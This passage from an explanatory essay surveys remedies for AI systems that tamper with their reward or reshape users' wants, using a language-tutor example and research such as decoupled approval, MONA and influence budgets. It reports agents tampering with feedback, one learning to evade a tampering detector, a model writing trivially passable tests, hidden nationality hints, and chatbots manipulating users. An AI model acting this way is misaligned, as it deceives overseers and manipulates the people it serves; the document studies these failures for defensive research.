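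A tutor with this kind of reward would gain nothing by convincing Ana that she is fluent. Its score would depend on how well it believes she speaks, and it would know that she can't order a coffee. This is an improvement on star ratings, but the tutor's judgment of her progress overrules her own. If Ana says the lessons are going badly and the tutor's model indicates otherwise, her complaint counts only as evidence, and the tutor could explain it away as impatience.

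The designers could instead reward the tutor for how satisfied it believes Ana is. That would give her wants more weight but bring back the incentive to coax her, because once she loved drills, the tutor would correctly believe she was satisfied.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard discusses the same incentive in an AI that models everyone alive and tries to satisfy them. He proposes that the AI use the values people had at the start. It would simulate each person as they were then, let the simulated person explore the future in an interactive display, and ask them to rate it from 0 to 1. Only the original people would count, so the AI couldn't gain by creating new people who are easier to please.

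This is an elaborate way of scoring the future by initial wants, and it could cause lock-in for the same reason. Hibbard therefore thinks the AI should relearn people's values from time to time, but warns that this is risky too. The existing proofs that an agent won't alter its own goal don't cover a goal that changes on a schedule. Everitt and colleagues' analysis suggests that an AI that planned for the next update would have a reason to keep people's values from changing before the update.

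### Three assumptions that people break

Everitt and colleagues' results about current-reward-function agents depend on three assumptions that are reasonable for a program in a sealed computer. They say these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and people can break all three.

One assumption is that the reward function doesn't act on the world. This can fail even for machines, for instance if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. People's wants affect the world all the time because people act on them. If Ana wants to learn Spanish badly enough, she practices every evening and talks to her neighbors. Suppose this makes each lesson worth 8 instead of 6 by the wants she had at sign-up. Ten lessons are then worth 80 instead of 60, so a tutor that scores the future by those wants has a reason to make her obsessed with Spanish, perhaps by inventing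 Marta. The tutor would have this reason even if it ignored later changes in its own goal, because it would be changing her wants to get her to practice more.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world, but Ana's wants carry a lot. If she suddenly asks for medical vocabulary, she may be ill or have a new job at a clinic, and either would affect how often she can study. A tutor that plans for changes in her wants could therefore have a reason to unsettle them just to see how she reacts. A tutor that ignores later changes can avoid this problem if it also assumes that it will learn nothing from her future wants.

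The remaining assumption is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, so nobody values the reward function itself. But people can care about what they will come to want, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Carroll and colleagues model these concerns only indirectly, through the scores people give to the AI's actions. They suggest that letting people judge changes in their wants directly could better represent personal autonomy.

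Suppose Ana had asked her tutor at sign-up to help her stay interested in Spanish through the dull middle months. Scoring the future by that wish would put her future wants back into the tutor's goal and give it a direct reason to shape what she wants in March. If its designers leave the wish out to remove that reason, the tutor no longer serves everything she asked for.

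## Can the AI be left without a reason or a means to change the person?

Deciding whose wants count doesn't stop Ana's tutor from changing her, because changing her may serve the wants the tutor follows. Other remedies target the path from the tutor's actions, through Ana, to its reward. Designers can try to block that path, stop rewarding the tutor for what it gains through it, or limit how much the tutor may change her.

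### Sealed channels and extra raters

The simplest way to protect a sensor is to put it where the agent can't reach it. This works for part of the human channel too. If the service keeps Ana's star ratings on a server that the tutor can't write to, the tutor can't forge them. If she rates lessons on a private form, the tutor can't reward or punish her for a particular rating, so pressuring her is less effective.

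Sealing the form doesn't protect Ana herself. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gets its user hooked on games because her preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy. She gives honest high ratings, and they arrive unaltered.

Designers who can't seal a channel can add others and compare them. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out when comparison is enough in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Like REALab, their model has a corruption function that can alter the reward before it reaches the agent. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot can't conclude that the shower reward is false, because the false reward could be the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's loss as the true reward it misses compared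 with an agent that knew the truth. They prove that if every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can get its worst-case loss below half of the worst possible.

The robot can learn what the shower is worth only by standing in it, where the sensor is broken. If it can also ask someone in the kitchen, it has a second source of information. Suppose that the information the agent receives is corrupt in at most *q* states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent aiming at true reward can bring its average loss down to zero if it can learn about every state either from a state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2*q* states. With more than 2*q* states, the accurate reports outnumber the corrupt ones.

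For Ana's tutor, the nearest equivalent is a panel of raters. With five raters, the majority is right as long as the tutor misleads no more than two. If the tutor has a 20 percent chance of misleading each rater, independently of the others, it misleads a majority about 6 percent of the time. But if a trick works either on everyone or on no one, it misleads the majority 20 percent of the time, the same as with a single rater. Real raters are probably somewhere in between. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people judged the trained model's answers separately and still approved about two thirds of the wrong ones, so a vote might not have helped much.

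Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits faulty sensors, where the fault depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about. They think systematic human misjudgment needs different assumptions.

A panel helps even less when Ana's wants change, because twenty strangers who find drills dull can't establish that Ana does. The most relevant second opinion would come from Ana before the lessons began, but relying on it means scoring the lessons by her initial wants, which risks lock-in.

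When cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that optimizes less strongly. It chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. They tested this in a grid of 25 squares, where one square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing and several others were worth 0.9. An ordinary agent settled on the false square and averaged about 0.01 in true reward. The randomizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold.

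Choosing at random among high-scoring plans works when most of those plans are good. In Ana's ten-session course, good conversation lessons earn 60 points, and the only way to earn more is to change what she wants. A tutor that chose at random among plans scoring above 60 would therefore always change what she wants.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the channel open and try to make tampering unprofitable. Each round of their method has five steps:

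1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions from its current policy, independently of each other.
3. It carries out one of them.
4. It asks a supervisor how much she approves of the other, taking long-term consequences into account. What the agent has just done may distort her answer.
5. Training uses the answer to make the action in the question more or less likely. The action that the agent carried out gets no credit.

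Suppose Ana's honest approval is 6 for teaching and 3 for flattery, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 points to whatever she rates next. If she rates what the tutor has just done, flattery gets 8 and teaching gets 6. With decoupled approval, the extra 5 points go to whichever action the tutor happens to ask about. If the tutor flatters her half the time, teaching averages 8.5 and flattery 5.5. Teaching is ahead by 3 points, as it would be if flattery had no effect on her mood.

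Uesato and colleagues prove this for any distortion that adds the same amount to every answer. The observed approval of an action *k* in situation *s* is then δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where δ is the true approval and the distortion *c* depends on what the agent did but not on *k*. Because the agent chooses *k* independently of the action it takes, *c* adds the same amount to every option on average and doesn't affect the comparison.

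They tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where feedback consists of blocks that the agents can push. The agents had to collect apples and unlock a door to reach a larger apple.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty when a detector noticed tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
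| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which it couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval therefore reduced tampering to about the accidental rate.

The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. The agent that trained against it learned to alternate between two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Williams and colleagues' chatbots similarly moved to a kind of manipulation that their judge didn't detect.

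The approval in this experiment came from a program that had learned from the true reward, so it was accurate unless the agent disturbed the blocks. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had taken, which is harder than judging what she has just seen.

The bigger problem is the assumption that tampering raises all ratings equally. That may be roughly true of a bribe or a good mood, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strong for many real settings and fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise approval of themselves. Convincing Ana that easy tests prove her progress is one such action, since it raises her approval of easy tests, and coaxing her toward drills is another.

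Suppose that Ana has come to love drills with probability *p* by the time the tutor asks her. With the ratings from the natural-shifts example, her expected approval is higher for drills than for conversation when *p* is above one third. Training discourages drills when *p* is below that point but encourages them when it is above, which makes her still more likely to love them. So decoupled approval might keep a tutor from starting to coax its students, but it could make matters worse if many of them had already changed. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, though they haven't proved it.

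### Rewarding one step at a time

Most of the improvement in the REALab results came from approval alone, before any decoupling. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time will tamper if it comes across an opportunity, but it has no reason to spend time creating one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent in state *s* picks the action *a* that maximizes

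*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards.

A MONA agent instead maximizes

*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*),

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still work toward distant goals, but training rewards only those steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

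A coaxing session would earn Ana's tutor a 3, and the later 9s would not count toward that session's score. An overseer who read the lesson plan would have no reason to predict that dull conversation practice would help her Spanish. A good lesson would earn a 6 and a favorable forecast from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a form of sensor tampering. An agent in a small grid earned 1 point for pushing one of two blocks into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game once it saw a block fall in. The agent could get both blocks into the hole and earn 2 points, minus a small penalty for each move, if it first pushed a block into the camera's line of sight. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped. Its forecasts came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers made the forecasts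 less accurate, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task at all, but it still did well without tampering at some planning length.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it did worse on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones.

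Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of diagram as the path test to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making the overseer think an action will turn out well. They say MONA can't stop flattery, which brings a reward within a single step. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots mostly on conversations of one or two turns, and the chatbots still learned to talk users out of their trips. The length of a step also matters, because if a whole ten-session course counts as one step, the coaxing happens within that step.

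Approval must also be a forecast rather than a score based on later results. In another experiment, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries. When approval of each summary depended on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it, the model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, because nationality predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. By the same reasoning, if an overseer approved lesson plans according to how satisfied past students were at the end, plans that relied on coaxing would win approval.

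MONA can also prevent good teaching that the overseer doesn't understand. Ana's other tutor would get credit for the Machado poem only if somebody expected it to do her good. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because people could still detect and fix most of those systems' tampering.

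### Clickbait

Looking only one step ahead can also encourage an AI to change people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show its user clickbait. She clicks on it, is disappointed, and trusts later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead counts the click but not the later loss of trust.

Suppose a trusting user gives the system 5 points for an honest headline and 8 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives it 2 and 3. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait. If the first clickbait headline disillusions the user, the system earns 8 + 9 × 3 = 35 points over ten steps, whereas honest headlines would have earned 50. A system that planned further ahead would account for the lost points, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

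A longer horizon has the opposite effect on coaxing, because it gives the AI time to influence people slowly and make up for any satisfaction lost along the way. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with one irreversible change in a person's wants and an AI that maximizes the sum of her satisfaction at each moment. If her average satisfaction after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then changing her is optimal over a long enough horizon. Ana meets this condition because she rates drills 9 after the change and conversation 6 before it. So no single horizon protects people from both clickbait and coaxing.

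### Ignoring what the AI gains through the person

An AI can keep a long horizon if its designers give it no credit for what it achieves by changing someone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs are. Removing this credit leaves the AI with no incentive to promote any particular beliefs, so its designers don't have to decide which ones are right.

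To score an action *a*, the method needs a default action *ā* for comparison. It predicts how the delicate part of the world, *Z*, would develop after the default action, which gives *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>. It then calculates the reward that *a* would bring if *Z* developed in that way:

*U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>).

If the default is an ordinary lesson, Ana would go on wanting conversation, so coaxing followed by drills scores 30 over ten sessions and conversation scores 60. This method is close to scoring by the wants she would have had without the AI, but it removes more of the incentive to change her. Scoring by her original wants left the tutor a reason to invent the classmate Marta. Here, inventing Marta adds nothing to the score, because the tutor calculates Ana's practice as if she had never become obsessed with catching up.

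Designers must decide what counts as delicate. If they include everything in Ana's mind, that covers her Spanish, and the tutor gets no credit for teaching her. If they include only her wants and her opinion of the course, the tutor can teach grammar but has no incentive to help her come to love poetry. Pressure is hard to handle this way because it acts on her rating, which the tutor also needs in order to learn about its lessons.

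A system that ignores the benefits of changing a person also ignores the harms. In the clickbait example, it would score every step as if the user still trusted it, so clickbait would appear to earn 80 points over ten steps and honest headlines 50. Carroll and colleagues list clickbait among the cases where scoring by a person's counterfactual wants can still lead to undesirable influence.

The AI may also change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear many opposing influences and can think for themselves. Attachment to a companion may be less stable. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long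 study, people who talked to warm chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship, although the chatbots got no reward for causing this.

*Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is also difficult to calculate. Beyond a single step, designers generally can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect comes from changing the person, so they need a causal model of how she changes.

### Charging for change

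If an AI can change people without having any reason to, designers may want to limit the change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what a system showed its users and what they chose. The model forecasts how a new recommender would change those users' preferences, so designers can check before releasing it. They compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes that they are willing to trust. The distance between the two is

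*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>π</sup> − *x*<sub>*t*</sub> · *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup>].

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the item the user picks at step *t* under the recommender π, *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>π</sup> is her preferences at that step, and *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup> is the preferences she would have had after a safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. *D* is therefore the extra value she sees in her choices because the recommender changed her preferences.

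If Ana's original wants are the safe ones, coaxing followed by drills has a distance *D* of 78 − 30 = 48. Suppose the designers subtract half of *D* from the tutor's reward. Coaxing then earns 78 − 24 = 54, while good conversation lessons, whose distance is zero, still earn 60.

Now suppose the other tutor gives two conversation lessons, which Ana rates 6, and then eight poetry lessons, which she rates 9. The total is 84. If she would originally have rated poetry 4, the distance is 40 and the course scores 84 − 20 = 64, so the tutor keeps it. If she would originally have rated poetry 2, the distance is 56 and the course scores 84 − 28 = 56, so the tutor drops it. The penalty depends on how much her taste changed, not on whether the change was good for her, so it is largest for teachers who win over the most reluctant students.

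Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline and prefer the preferences a person would develop with a random recommender, as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. In their experiments with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove preferences toward one spot, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. By their measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. They acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will also penalize harmless changes.

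Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit instead of a price. Let θ<sub>*t*</sub> be the person's preferences at time *t*, π the AI's policy, and π<sub>0</sub> a baseline policy. Her divergence from the baseline at time *t* is the distance *d* between her average preferences under the two policies:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]).

The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole course must stay within an influence budget *B*, and Δ(*t*) must never exceed a limit δ<sub>max</sub>.

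Suppose Ana's liking for drills would stay at 0 under the baseline, but coaxing raises it to 0.5 in the first session and to 1 from the second session on. Over ten sessions this uses 0.5 + 9 × 1 = 9.5 units, so a budget of 5 would prevent it. A lasting change counts against the budget again at every session, so a love of poetry that lasted a year would use far more of the budget than a craze for drills that lasted a week.

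As written, δ<sub>max</sub> limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. Even a very gradual change therefore eventually reaches the limit. The formula also compares averages, so if a tutor were equally likely to make Ana love drills or hate them, the two effects could cancel out and count as no change.

How much of the budget a change uses depends on the baseline. A student's love of Machado uses all of it if the baseline is no lessons, but little of it if the baseline is a human tutor who would also have shown her the poems. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. An AI that helped someone stop wanting a drug would be moving her away from that baseline.

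They separately require that the factual error in beliefs that shape a person's wants not increase, on average, from one step to the next. This would stop a tutor from telling Ana she is fluent, if somebody can measure how wrong she is. It wouldn't stop the drills, because in that case she has no false belief about her Spanish.

The strictest version allows the AI no influence over what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that may maximize a person's satisfaction only if her wants develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the best option for such an AI is to do nothing.

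### A veto for every possible Ana

To allow some beneficial influence, Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the total value of policy π according to the person in cognitive state θ, and let π<sub>noop</sub> be the policy of doing nothing. The AI may follow π only if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ that some policy could bring about.

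Every version of the person that the AI could produce must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

The rule stops the AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since the original Bob objects. It also stops the AI from nudging Diana to exercise, because tired Diana objects and her numbers are the same as Bob's.

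For Ana, the result depends on how much she values having no lessons. Suppose any version of her would give a free evening 5 points, so ten free evenings are worth 50. The original Ana vetoes coaxing and drills, which she gives only 30. She accepts the conversation course, which she gives 60, but a drill-loving Ana would give it only 30 and veto it. The drill-loving Ana has this veto even if she would exist only as a result of the tutor's coaxing. Since both plans are vetoed, there is nothing the tutor may do.

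Suppose a free evening is worth only 1. Both courses beat inaction for both versions of Ana, so coaxing is allowed too. Looking for improvements doesn't settle the choice between them, because the original Ana prefers conversation and the drill-loving Ana prefers drills. The rule is therefore very cautious when inaction is a good option, but gives little protection when inaction is a bad one.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule would probably recommend it often in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but suggest that if some version of the person would reject every action a system could take, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it. That question is reasonable for a recommender system that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but less reasonable for a school, because the rule would forbid teaching mathematics to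 a child who could grow up to hate it.

The table applies each remedy to the three kinds of change.

| Remedy | Report change | Belief change | Want change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed ratings and extra raters | Prevents forgery and reduces pressure | Helps if the AI can't mislead most raters at once | Helps little, since other raters can't speak for Ana |
| Decoupled approval | Works if pressure raises all ratings equally | Fails if a false belief favors the action that caused it | May keep coaxing from starting, but can reinforce it once it is common |
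| MONA | Doesn't stop pressure that works in one step | Stops deception that needs several steps, but not flattery | Removes the reward for slow coaxing, but not for quick changes |
| Path-specific objectives | Hard to apply, because the AI needs the rating | Removes the incentive if beliefs count as delicate | Removes the incentive, but allows side effects |
| Penalties for preference shifts | Not designed for it | Catches it only if her choices change | Discourages large changes, including good ones |
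| Influence budget | Not designed for it | Needs a separate limit on factual error | Limits change relative to a chosen baseline |
| Unanimity rule | Assumes that designers already know her real opinion | Blocks it if any version of her would prefer inaction | Blocks it on the same condition, and can block teaching too |
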